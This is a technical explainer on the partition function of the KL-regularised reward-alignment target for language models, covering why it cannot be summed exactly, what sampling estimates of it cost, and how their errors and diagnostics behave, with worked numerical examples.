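# The cost of estimating a language model's partition function by sampling, and how best-of-n trades compute for reward

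## A language model, a reward and the distribution that combines them

Aligning a language model to a reward means making its high-scoring responses more likely while keeping its existing fluency and knowledge. The usual formulation of this problem has an exact solution. Each response's new probability is its probability under the original model multiplied by an exponential function of its reward, then divided by the total of these products over all possible responses so that the new probabilities add up to one. That total is called the partition function, or normaliser. It includes a term for every sequence of text the model could write, which is far too many to enumerate, so practitioners estimate it, use methods that avoid it, or pick the best of a few sampled responses.

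### The reference model

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Byte-pair encoding, a common way to build the vocabulary, repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into a new symbol. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) gives the size of the resulting vocabulary as on the order of ten thousand tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, which gives the probability of each token coming next.

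A model that writes this way, one token at a time and each conditioned on everything before it, is autoregressive. The probability of a whole response y = (y₁, …, y_T) to a prompt x is the product of its next-token probabilities:

```
π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)
```

A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 therefore has probability 0.18. The product form makes it easy to sample a response, by drawing tokens in order until the model emits an end marker, and to compute the probability of any given response, by running the model over it and multiplying the token probabilities.

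The reference model, π_ref, is the language model before any reward is applied. It has usually been pretrained on a large corpus and then fine-tuned on example answers, so it already follows instructions fairly well.

### The reward model

A reward is a function r(x, y) that assigns a number to a response. For some tasks a program can compute the number, for instance by running unit tests on generated code. No such program exists for helpfulness or tone, so developers train a second neural network, the reward model, on human judgements.

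Those judgements are typically comparisons. Labellers see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and the Bradley–Terry model connects their choices to a score. In the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use, the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

```
P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]
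                          = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))
```

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a gap of one unit gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the collected pairs, with y_w the response the labeller chose and y_l the one the labeller rejected. If the network scores the winner two units above the loser, the loss on that pair is about 0.13. If it has them the wrong way round by the same margin, the loss is about 2.13, and the update pushes the two scores apart in the right direction.

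The reward model is usually a language model with one extra linear layer that maps the internal state at the last token to a single number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats this as the default design. It also reports that labellers for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, ranked four to nine responses per prompt. Nine responses yield 36 closely related pairs, so the developers averaged the loss over each prompt's pairs to stop the reward model from overfitting.

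Only differences between rewards enter the Bradley–Terry formula, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) accordingly warns against reading the absolute score as a probability. The scores also reflect noise in the human judgments used to train the reward model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite two well-known projects in which pairs of annotators agreed 68% and 72% of the time. A reward model fitted to such data only approximates what people want and can be wrong.

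*The Hitchhiker's Guide* describes pairwise Bradley–Terry training as the dominant way to train reward models, whereas *CDRRM* (2026), a paper on reward models that judge by explicit rubrics, reports a shift towards generative reward models, which write a critique before giving a verdict. Lambert describes learning from human preferences as one part of a larger training process that also includes reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks. The mathematics below applies to any of these approaches as long as each response receives a number. A judge that only picks the better of two responses does not provide one directly.

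### The objective and its optimum

A policy is any rule for producing responses, so every language model is one. Korbak and colleagues point out that the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, or spreads it over the top scorers if several tie. They blame this collapse for the repetitive, less fluent text that researchers had observed after reward maximisation in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. Better data would not prevent the collapse, because it happens even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

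The remedy is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which requires a measure of distance between distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-ratio of their probabilities:

```
KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]
```

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, because the average is taken over responses from the new policy, π. If the policy always gives the same response, and that response has a probability of 1% under the reference model, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats. Developers estimate the divergence by sampling responses from the policy and averaging the log-ratio, since they can compute the exact probability of each response under both models.

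The objective is then expected reward minus the penalty:

```
J(π) = E_π[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)
```

E_π is the average over responses that π generates, and β is a positive number that sets the penalty per nat of divergence from the reference model. At β = 0.5, each extra nat must raise the average reward by at least half a unit to be worthwhile. A smaller β lets the reward move π further from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give another reason for the penalty besides preserving diversity. The reward model learned from responses resembling the reference model's, and its scores are less reliable on other responses.

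The best policy comes out in four lines, here with the arguments x and y left off:

```
J(π) = E_π[r − β log(π / π_ref)]
     = −β · E_π[log(π / (π_ref · exp(r/β)))]
     = −β · E_π[log(π / π∗)] + β log Z
     = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π∗)
```

The first line moves the penalty inside the average, and the second rewrites r as β log exp(r/β) and gathers everything into one logarithm. The product π_ref · exp(r/β) is positive but does not sum to one, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Dividing it by its own sum makes it one:

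```
π∗(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)
```

That division produces the term β log Z in the third line. The last line holds because the average log-ratio is, by definition, a KL divergence. Since Z does not depend on π, maximizing J means minimizing KL(π‖π∗), which is zero only when π equals π∗, the target distribution. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the proof in this compact form, and Rafailov and colleagues reach the same result in an appendix.

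The derivation also shows that no policy can score above β log Z, where Z is the normaliser, and that a policy's shortfall is exactly β times its divergence from the target. Knowing Z would therefore make it possible to measure how far a trained model falls below the maximum score. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, proves the result on the condition that Z is finite, which always holds when rewards have an upper limit. Dymetman also traces the exponential form through statistical physics and control theory, where Todorov and Kappen had derived it independently by 2007, and judges that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

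Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and the target as the posterior. This is useful in practice because it separates two ways to fail. The target can be wrong because the reward doesn't match what people want, or the target can be right but the method for reaching it poor. More computation helps only with the second problem. If the target is wrong, more computation can make the policy worse by bringing it closer to that target.

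Adding a constant c to every reward for a prompt multiplies Z by exp(c/β) but does not change the target distribution, because the same factor appears in the numerator and the denominator. A Bradley–Terry reward model determines rewards only up to such a constant, so the value of Z for one prompt cannot be interpreted until a zero point for the reward is chosen. The same freedom lets direct preference optimisation, a training method, cancel Z. The difference between β log Z and the reference model's average reward does not depend on c, and it equals the largest improvement in the objective that any policy can achieve.

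### Three responses, worked by hand

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives A, a mediocre answer, 90% of the time, B 9% of the time, and C, the best answer, 1% of the time. Let β = 0.5, so that exp(r/β) = exp(2r).

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | exp(r/β) | Product | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.900 | 0.43 |
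| B | 0.09 | 1 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.01 | 2 | 54.60 | 0.546 | 0.26 |

The products sum to Z ≈ 2.11, and dividing each product by Z gives the last column. C's probability rises from 1% to 26%, but A is still the most likely answer, because the reference model makes A 90 times as likely as C, and C's higher reward offsets that by a factor of only about 55.

The expected reward is about 0.83 under the target and 0.11 under the reference model, and the KL divergence between them is about 0.92 nats. The target's objective value is therefore 0.83 − 0.5 × 0.92 ≈ 0.37, which matches β log Z = 0.5 × log 2.11 ≈ 0.37. The reference model scores 0.11 because its KL penalty is zero. Always answering C earns the full reward of 2 but has a KL penalty of 0.5 × 4.6 = 2.3, so it scores −0.30, which is lower than the reference model's score.

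Changing β changes the picture quickly:

| β | Z | Target probability of C | Expected reward | KL (nats) | β log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 2.11 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| 0.25 | 35.6 | 0.84 | 1.81 | 3.67 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 4.85 million | 0.9996 | 2.00 | 4.60 | 1.54 |

As β grows, the target approaches the reference model and β log Z falls towards the reference model's average reward of 0.11. As β shrinks towards 0, the target concentrates on C and β log Z rises towards the highest available reward, 2. When many responses share the highest reward, the limit includes all of them. Dai and Du (2026) note in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that if a checker awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the target approaches the reference model conditioned on being correct as β goes to 0, with the relative odds of its correct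 answers unchanged.

The sum is easy to compute for three responses, but real text has too many possible responses to list. Each term of Z is a reference probability times exp(r/β), so Z is also the average of exp(r/β) over responses sampled from the reference model. Dai and Du stress that estimating this average requires only samples and their rewards, not the model's parameters or token probabilities, so it is possible even for a model that a company offers only through a paid interface. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, add that Z depends on the responses only through the distribution of their rewards, and that the difficulty comes from the distribution's right tail, where rare, high rewards dominate the average. The last row of the table, with β = 0.1, is a small example. Nearly all of Z comes from C, and someone who draws twenty responses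 will miss C about 82% of the time, in which case the estimate will be more than two hundred times too small.

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference model and returns the one the reward model scores highest. It uses the same samples and rewards that an estimate of Z would use, but does not compute Z.

A fixed budget of samples and reward-model calls can be used to estimate the constant Z or to find a better answer. How large a budget does a usable estimate of Z require, and which tasks need one? When a task doesn't need one, how much does the same computation raise the reward, and how far can we trust that reward?

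## Why the normaliser cannot be summed exactly

*Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) studies a distribution with the same form as the target, but with a learned score for the whole text in place of the reward. The vocabulary had 50,096 tokens and the generated continuations were 40 tokens long, roughly thirty words, so the normaliser had 50,096⁴⁰ terms, or about 10¹⁸⁸. A computer adding a billion billion terms every second since the Big Bang would have added fewer than 10³⁶ of them. Each further token multiplies the number of terms by 50,096, and if responses can have any length, the sum has infinitely many terms.

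### Local and global normalisation

The reference model is itself a probability distribution over those 10¹⁸⁸ continuations, yet nobody needs a sum of that size to normalise it. The softmax normalises each next-token distribution separately, which takes 50,096 terms per position, or about two million for all 40 positions in a response. The probabilities of whole responses then add up to one automatically. The reason becomes clear when the sum over all responses is nested, with the last token innermost:

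```
Σ_y π_ref(y|x) = Σ_y₁ π_ref(y₁|x) [ Σ_y₂ π_ref(y₂|x, y₁) [ … Σ_y₄₀ π_ref(y₄₀|x, y₁, …, y₃₉) ] ]
```

The innermost sum equals one whatever the first 39 tokens are, so it drops out. The sum over token 39 is then innermost and drops out too, and so on back to the first token. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) presents this local normalisation as the way to avoid global normalisation, which divides once by the total over all complete strings. Miranda (2026), in *Why Energy-Based Models?*, compares the two to repaying the same debt in small instalments or in one balloon payment.

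Multiplying each term by exp(r(x, y)/β) stops the cancellation. The innermost sum now contains a reward that depends on all 40 tokens, so its value is different for each of the 50,096³⁹ possible 39-token openings. A reward model that gives a complete answer one score provides no way to split that score into a contribution from each token.

The target does still have a token-by-token form. Let W(s) be the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's completions of a partial response s. Then, for a next token a,

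```
π∗(a|x, s) = π_ref(a|x, s) · W(s + a) / W(s)

W(s) = Σ_a π_ref(a|x, s) · W(s + a)
```

and Z is W of the empty response. Each correction to a next-token probability therefore requires a normaliser for the rest of the text. Deng and colleagues could compute the probabilities exactly only at the last position, where trying all 50,096 tokens is feasible, and they used that position to check their sampling estimates elsewhere. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, show that the correspondence is exact in both directions, and that the recursion is a case of the soft Bellman equation from reinforcement learning. An ordinary autoregressive model that matches the target therefore exists in principle, but calculating its next-token scores requires the W values. Dai and Du point out that summing over the later tokens is as intractable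 as Z itself, and that autoregressive models avoid the calculation by training a network to output the result directly.

### Why a shortcut is unlikely

A sum with a huge number of terms can still be easy to compute. If every response has reward zero, the 10¹⁸⁸ terms add up to exactly one. If the reward depends only on the first token, 50,096 terms are enough, because the sums over later tokens all equal one. To rule out a shortcut that works for every reward, computer scientists use a reduction, which shows that a fast exact method for Z would also solve a problem widely believed to have no fast solution.

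Suppose a model writes m tokens, each 0 or 1 with probability one half, and let the tokens stand for the true-or-false values of m variables in a logical formula. The reward is 1 if the values make the formula true and 0 otherwise. Each of the 2^m responses has probability 1/2^m. If N of them satisfy the formula, those N have weight exp(1/β) and the rest have weight 1, so

```
Z = [N · e^(1/β) + (2^m − N)] / 2^m = 1 + (e^(1/β) − 1) · N / 2^m
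```

The formula "a and (b or c)" is true for three of the eight assignments. At β = 1 its normaliser Z is about 1.644, and from that value we can solve for the number of satisfying assignments, N = 3. An exact method for computing Z could therefore count the solutions of any formula. This counting problem, #SAT, is #P-hard, which means a fast algorithm for it would also give a fast way to solve every other problem of counting solutions that are individually easy to check. Yet sampling from this model takes only coin tosses, and scoring a sample takes one evaluation of the formula.

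The language model can also make the normaliser hard to compute. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) constructs a model that writes m random bits, ends the response at once if they satisfy a given Boolean formula, and otherwise writes one more token before ending. The probability that a response has exactly m + 1 tokens, including the end marker, is then N/2^m, where N is the number of satisfying assignments. If the reward is 1 for that length and 0 for any other, computing the normaliser is as hard as #SAT, even though the reward is very simple and each next-token probability is quick to compute. Pachet and Roy also prove that finding a model's most probable response is NP-hard, so even the largest term in a sum can be hard to find.

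The same gap between sampling and summing appears outside text. *Probabilistic Structured Predictors* (Vembu, Gärtner and Boley, 2009) considers closed loops through a set of points, which are easy to sample uniformly. The paper uses scores so large that if a loop can visit every point along permitted links, that loop alone outweighs all the others combined. Computing the partition function would then show whether such a loop exists, which is an NP-hard problem.

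### Exact and approximate answers

These proofs concern exact values, and approximating Z can be far easier. With the logical formula and β = 1, every weight is either 1 or 2.72, so the average over a thousand samples has a standard error below 3% of Z, whatever the formula. Recovering N for a formula with 100 variables would require knowing Z to about 30 decimal places.

A small β removes this advantage. With 100 variables and β = 0.014, a single satisfying assignment raises Z from 1 to more than 3, so even a rough estimate would show whether the formula has a solution. Similarly, Vembu and colleagues prove hardness using scores that grow with the number of points, but their approximation method is efficient when the range of scores stays fixed. In alignment, the corresponding quantity is the range of r/β.

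Hardness results also describe the worst case over a whole family of models and rewards. A reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness differs from a logical formula chosen to be difficult, and these theorems don't imply that its normaliser is either hard or easy to approximate. The difficulty depends on how much of the sum comes from responses that the reference model rarely produces.

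### Responses of unlimited length

Lin and McCarthy (2022), in *On the Uncomputability of Partition Functions In Energy-Based Sequence Models*, prove a stronger result for strings of unlimited length. For some families of scoring rules, no algorithm can compute every normaliser, however long it runs. They give each binary string of length n a weight of 1/3^(n+1). There are 2^n strings of each length n, so the weights over all lengths add up to 1. For a given computer program, they add a bonus k to the weight of any string that records a complete run of the program from start to halt. Such a record is quick to check, so each weight is quick to compute. A deterministic program with no input has one such record if it halts and none if it runs forever, so the normaliser Z is either 1 + k or 1. An algorithm that computed Z for every program would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing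 proved no algorithm can do.

Approximating Z does not help, because k can be as large as needed to separate the two cases. Lin and McCarthy show that, for any fixed factor, no randomised algorithm can guarantee an estimate within that factor of Z with probability above two thirds. They also construct a single scoring rule for which Z is either 1 or 2, but the standard axioms of mathematics, if consistent, cannot prove which. These results apply to transformers, the networks behind current language models, if their arithmetic has unlimited precision.

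The construction depends on a reward with no upper limit. The starting weights are the probabilities of a simple reference model that writes 0, writes 1 or stops, each with probability one third. To give a record of length n a bonus of k, exp(r/β) must equal 1 + k · 3^(n+1), so the reward must grow in proportion to the length of the record. If the reward has a known maximum R, each weight is at most exp(R/β) times the reference model's probability. Lin and McCarthy prove that Z is then computable. Very long responses have so little total probability that a finite sum comes as close to Z as desired, provided that the reference model always stops eventually.

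A limit on response length, which deployed systems impose, also makes Z computable, but the computation can still take too long to be practical. Lin and McCarthy note that, under a standard complexity assumption, no polynomial-time estimator can guarantee a good approximation for every efficiently computable scoring rule on strings of limited length.

### When dynamic programming works

The recursion for W takes little compute when many partial responses have the same probabilities and added rewards for every continuation. Suppose the next-token probabilities depend only on the previous token, and the reward is a sum of scores for neighbouring pairs of tokens. Two partial responses of the same length that end in the same token then meet this condition, so a program can merge them and keep one running total per final token.

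In a small example of the method, the tokens are a and b, each with probability one half at every position, and the weight exp(r/β) triples each time one b directly follows another.

| Tokens so far | Total for strings ending in a | Total for strings ending in b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.75 |

Each row needs only the row above. The last entry, for example, is 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 3 × 1.00 = 1.75. For three-token responses, Z is 0.75 + 1.75 = 2.5, which matches the sum over all eight strings. This is the forward algorithm used in sequence-labelling models. *SynJax* (2023), a paper on a software library for such models, gives the algorithm's complexity as proportional to m²n for m labels and length n. With 50,096 tokens and 40 positions, that is about 10¹¹ steps, which a modern processor can complete in seconds.

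*Computing a partition function of a generalized pattern-based energy over a semiring* (Takhanov, 2023) reports that the running time of generic dynamic programming grows as the vocabulary size raised to the length of the longest segment that receives a score. With five-token segments, it would take more than 10²⁵ steps for a 40-token response. Takhanov's algorithm is faster when each scoring rule lists the tokens allowed at each position of a segment, because its running time depends on the number of rules and their overlaps instead of the number of matching strings.

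Summing the normaliser exactly is practical only if the model and the reward can each be computed from a small summary of the sequence so far. In the coin-tossing example, the tosses are independent, but the reward depends on an arbitrary formula. Pachet and Roy's length reward needs only a counter, but their model depends on all m bits. Language model alignment usually meets neither condition, because a transformer can use all the preceding text and the reward model uses the whole response. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) describes both obstacles and gives the example that even the exact probability of a response ending in "love" requires a sum over roughly |V|^T sequences, where |V| is the vocabulary size and T is the response length.

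### One distribution instead of all the text

Since Z depends only on the distribution of rewards, the sum has a much shorter form, in which responses with the same reward share a term:

```
Z(x) = Σ_ρ P_ref(r = ρ | x) · exp(ρ/β)
```

Here P_ref(r = ρ | x) is the probability that a response from the reference model has reward ρ. For a continuous reward, an integral replaces the sum. The average of exp(t·r), as a function of t, is the moment generating function of r. Matrenok and colleagues use this to write Z(x) as the moment generating function of the reference model's rewards, evaluated at t = 1/β.

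If the distribution of those rewards has a familiar form, Z follows from a textbook formula:

| Rewards under the reference model | Z |
|---|---|
| 1 with probability p, otherwise 0 | 1 + p(e^(1/β) − 1) |
| Normal, mean μ and standard deviation s | exp(μ/β + s²/(2β²)) |
| Exponential, mean μ | 1/(1 − μ/β) if β > μ, otherwise infinite |

The first row covers the logical formula, with p = N/2^m. The calculation is trivial once p is known, but finding p exactly requires counting the solutions, which is the hard part of the problem. For a learned reward model, nobody knows the reward distribution in advance, and it changes from prompt to prompt. Matrenok and colleagues avoid this by replacing each reward with its quantile among the reference model's rewards, which has a known distribution.

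When β is large, the mean and variance of the reward are enough to estimate β log Z, which is close to the mean plus the variance divided by 2β. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, this approximation gives 0.17 at β = 1, where the true value is 0.20. At β = 0.1 it gives 0.70, well below the true value of 1.54, because the rare response C now makes up almost the entire sum.

Z can be extremely sensitive to the tail of the reward distribution. Suppose rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and β = 0.1. The formula gives Z = e⁵⁰, but most of that value comes from rewards near 10, ten standard deviations above the mean. If no response could score above 4, only about one response in 32,000 would be affected, but Z would be a billion times smaller and β log Z would fall from 5.0 to about 2.9. Ten thousand responses drawn from the original distribution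 have about a 73% chance of including no reward above 4, in which case they provide no evidence to tell the two distributions apart.

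## Estimating the normaliser by sampling, and what it costs

Since Z is the average of exp(r/β) over responses from the reference model, the direct way to estimate it is to draw n responses to the prompt, give each one a weight wᵢ = exp(r(x, yᵢ)/β), and take the mean:

```
Ẑ = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_n) / n
```

The formula for this Monte Carlo estimate does not include the number of possible responses. Donald Knuth estimated a sum with about 1.6 × 10²⁴ terms, one for each self-avoiding path across a 10 × 10 grid, by generating random paths and averaging their weights. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, recount that Knuth saw huge fluctuations along the way, but an exact count later showed his estimate to be surprisingly accurate. However, a sample can miss the rare responses that contribute most of Z, as with response C at β = 0.1.

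### Error and bias

Every weight has expected value Z, so Ẑ is unbiased: over many repetitions of the whole procedure it averages to Z, even with n = 1. How far a single run strays depends on the relative variance of one weight:

```
v = Var(w) / Z² = E[w²] / Z² − 1
```

Averaging n independent weights divides the variance by n, so the relative standard error of Ẑ is √(v/n). Cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many samples.

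Since w² = exp(2r/β), the average of w² is the normaliser at β/2. In the example with responses A, B and C, Z is 2.11 at β = 0.5 and 35.6 at β = 0.25, so v at β = 0.5 is 35.6/2.11² − 1 ≈ 7.0. The standard error is then 26% with 100 samples and 10% with 700.

Most uses of the normaliser need its logarithm, because β log Z is the highest score any policy can reach. The logarithm of Ẑ is biased low. Its curve flattens as it rises, so an overestimate of Z raises the logarithm by less than an equally large underestimate lowers it. A second-order expansion gives the size of the bias:

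```
E[log Ẑ] ≈ log Z − v/(2n)
```

In the three-response example, the estimate of log Z from a hundred samples is about 0.035 too low on average, which is 0.017 in units of reward. The approximation holds only when n is much larger than v.

Deng and colleagues use this bias to bracket the answer. Let T_n be log Ẑ from n samples. They take T_n as the lower estimate, and as the upper estimate

```
(2n − 1) · T_n − 2(n − 1) · T_(n−1)
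```

where T_(n−1) comes from leaving out one sample at a time. Substituting the bias formula shows why this works. The log Z terms add up to exactly one log Z, and the bias terms add up to +v/(2n), so the upper estimate is too high by as much as the lower one is too low. The bracket holds on average and for large n only.

With 100,000 samples, the two estimates were nearly equal. Deng and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, for which lower is better. On news text, their base model had a perplexity of 18.41, and adding the learned score lowered it to between 15.32 and 15.35. The upper estimate became stable beyond about 20,000 samples. They warn that both estimates may still be biased even when the gap between them is small. An underestimate of Z makes every text look more probable, so the model's perplexity comes out too low.

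### How the cost grows as β falls

Suppose the rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The relative variance is then v = exp(s²/β²) − 1, and the KL divergence of the target from the reference model is s²/(2β²). The average reward affects neither of them. With s = 1:

| β | Relative variance v | Samples for 10% error | KL (nats) | exp(KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
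| 1 | 1.72 | 172 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 53.6 | 5,360 | 2 | 7.4 |
| 0.3 | 66,900 | 6.7 million | 5.6 | 259 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | 2.7 × 10⁴⁵ | 50 | 5.2 × 10²¹ |

The difficulty of the estimate depends only on the ratio s/β. A reward with standard deviation 0.33 at β = 0.1 has a ratio of 3.3, which makes the estimate as hard as in the third row. That takes a lot of compute but is possible.

Matrenok and colleagues make the same calculation for β = 0.1, a value they describe as typical or even high for fine-tuning. They estimate that it requires about e¹⁰⁰ samples per prompt, which they round to 10⁴⁰, though e¹⁰⁰ is closer to 2.7 × 10⁴³. Even that many samples would leave a standard error as large as Z, and reducing the error to 10% of Z would take a hundred times more. A reward distribution whose right tail thins out faster than a normal distribution's can need far fewer samples, so their claim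 that any distribution with an infinite right tail needs at least as many is too strong.

### Why the variance overstates the need

Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the variance is a poor guide to the number of samples needed when the weights have a long tail. They prove that about exp(KL) samples are necessary and sufficient, where KL is the KL divergence of the target from the reference model. For β = 0.1 in the table, that is 5 × 10²¹ samples, which is still impossible to draw but smaller than the variance-based figure by a factor of more than 10²³.

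*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) explains why the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the KL divergence. Reweighting n samples produces a distribution over n points, and its KL divergence from equal weights is at most log n, which it reaches when one sample has all the weight. A thousand samples can therefore represent a shift of at most 6.9 nats, but the target at β = 0.1 is 50 nats away.

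The theorem has a bound for each direction. Let ρ = w/Z be the relative weight of a response drawn from the target. The average of log ρ is the KL divergence, and for any t ≥ 0:

```
n = exp(KL + t):   E|Ẑ/Z − 1| ≤ e^(−t/4) + 2·√P(log ρ > KL + t/2)

n = exp(KL − t):   P(Ẑ/Z ≥ 1 − δ) ≤ e^(−t/2) + P(log ρ ≤ KL − t/2)/(1 − δ)
```

The second bound holds for any δ between 0 and 1. With rewards of standard deviation 1 and β = 0.1, log ρ follows a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 10. For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.5, the bound gives at most a 3% chance that the estimate reaches half of Z.

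The variance implies a larger sample size because it depends on even rarer responses than Z does. In this example, most of Z comes from rewards near 10 standard deviations, while most of E[w²] comes from rewards near 20. Almost every run of a realistic length would miss the rewards near 20, but this barely affects the estimate of Z. They still affect the variance because it averages over all possible runs, including the extremely unlikely ones in which such a reward appears and makes the estimate far too high.

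Chatterjee and Diaconis also give a manageable example. In language-model terms, the reference model generates 100 random bits, and the target makes each bit a 1 with probability 0.7. A reward of one point per 1 produces this target at β ≈ 1.18. Their formulas give exp(KL) ≈ 3,700, whereas an estimate based on the variance suggests 2.8 million samples.

The experiment by Deng and colleagues fits the KL rule. Lowering perplexity from 18.41 to about 15.33 over 40 tokens raises the log-probability of a continuation by about 7.3 nats. If their model matched the distribution of real text, this gain would equal the KL divergence, and exp(7.3) is about 1,500. An estimate that settles beyond 20,000 samples is what we would expect from the theorem, although the divergence for an individual prompt could be well above the average.

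The required sample size can differ widely from exp(KL) when log ρ varies a lot. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) give an exact condition in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*. The estimate converges if and only if the relative weight of a response drawn from the target becomes negligible compared with n. When the scale of log ρ's fluctuations is unbounded, log n must exceed the KL divergence by much more than that scale.

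At β = 0.1 the fluctuations are 10 nats, and e⁵⁰ samples are barely enough for a useful estimate. A sample of that size contains rewards up to about 9.7, and rewards below that point contribute roughly 37% of Z, so a typical estimate is around 40% of the true value. For a typical run to come within 10% of Z, the sample must include rewards up to about 11.3, which requires around 10²⁹ samples. The figure of 10⁴⁵ is for a stricter criterion, a root-mean-square error of 10% over all runs.

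The two ways of counting sometimes roughly agree. *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) studies rare events in systems with little random noise, using sampling distributions already shifted towards the event. As the noise shrinks, the number of samples needed grows at the same rate whether it is calculated from the variance or the KL divergence, though the constants differ. The two counts also nearly agree when the reward is 1 or 0 and β is small, because the correct responses all have the same weight and make up almost the whole target.

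### Estimates that fail without warning

The highest reward among a thousand samples from the normal distribution is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. At β = 0.1, the response with that reward accounts for most of the estimate, and log Ẑ is about 26, while the true log Z is 50. The error is 2.4 in units of reward, and the estimate of Z is too small by a factor of more than 10¹⁰.

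The usual error bar doesn't reveal this. Researchers estimate the variance of Ẑ from the same weights, as Σwᵢ²/n² − Ẑ²/n. Since Σwᵢ² can never exceed (Σwᵢ)², the resulting standard error is always smaller than the estimate itself, however wrong the estimate is. Chatterjee and Diaconis plotted this error bar for the 100-bit example with up to a million samples, and it stayed fairly small even at sample sizes where the actual error was large. They also prove that for any tolerance there is a sample size, the same for every problem, at which an estimate will probably pass the test. Some problems need more samples than that, so the test will probably pass their estimates too early. The proven limit on this sample size is astronomically large, so the theorem shows that the test's logic is flawed but doesn't predict when the test will fail in practice.

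A table in Sanz-Alonso's paper contains an example of the same problem. It lists the sample sizes needed for a standard normal distribution and a copy shifted by 3.5, which corresponds to s = 1 and β = 0.29 here. Sanz-Alonso estimated the relative variance v from 10⁸ samples and reported that about 10⁴ samples were needed. The exact variance is e^12.25 − 1, which gives a required sample size of about 173,000. The estimate was too low because most of E[w²] comes from samples near 7, and 10⁸ draws rarely include one above 5.6.

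Rewards of 1 or 0 can fail even more quietly. Take a task on which the reference model succeeds 1% of the time, with β = 0.1. A success has weight e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026 and a failure has weight 1, so Z ≈ 221. The result of drawing 50 responses depends entirely on the number of successes:

| Successes in 50 responses | Probability | Ẑ | log Ẑ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.5% | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 30.6% | 441 | 6.1 |
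| 2 | 7.6% | 882 | 6.8 |
| 3 or more | 1.4% | 1,322 or more | 7.2 or more |

The average of Ẑ over all outcomes is 221, the correct value, but no single run can produce an estimate near 221. In 60% of runs, the estimate is exactly 1 and its estimated variance is exactly 0. The average of log Ẑ is about 2.5, which is 2.9 nats below the true value of 5.4. With v ≈ 98, the bias formula would predict a shortfall of only 1 nat, but 50 samples are too few for the formula to apply.

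Effective sample size is a common check on the weights:

```
ESS = (w₁ + … + w_n)² / (w₁² + … + w_n²)
```

The effective sample size equals n when all weights are the same and falls towards 1 as a single weight dominates the rest. For large n it approaches n/(1 + v). In the three-response example at β = 0.5, a thousand responses from the reference model are therefore equivalent to about 125 drawn directly from the target. When the variance is infinite, Sanz-Alonso suggests instead dividing n by the exponential of the KL divergence between the normalised weights and equal weights.

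The effective sample size (ESS) reveals the normal-distribution failure, since a thousand samples at β = 0.1 usually have an ESS below 3. It doesn't reveal the failure with rewards of 1 or 0, because fifty unsuccessful responses all have weight 1 and so have an ESS of 50, the maximum.

Chatterjee and Diaconis recommend averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated batches, and accepting the estimate only if this average is below a threshold such as 1%. For Knuth's paths, the average share was above 20% with a thousand samples and tiny with 100,000. They prove that a small share is necessary for an accurate estimate, but show that it isn't sufficient with a counterexample in which one rare point holds half of the target's probability. The same problem arises for a task with a success rate of one in a million. A thousand responses will almost certainly all fail, each will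 have a 0.1% share, and the estimate will pass the check.

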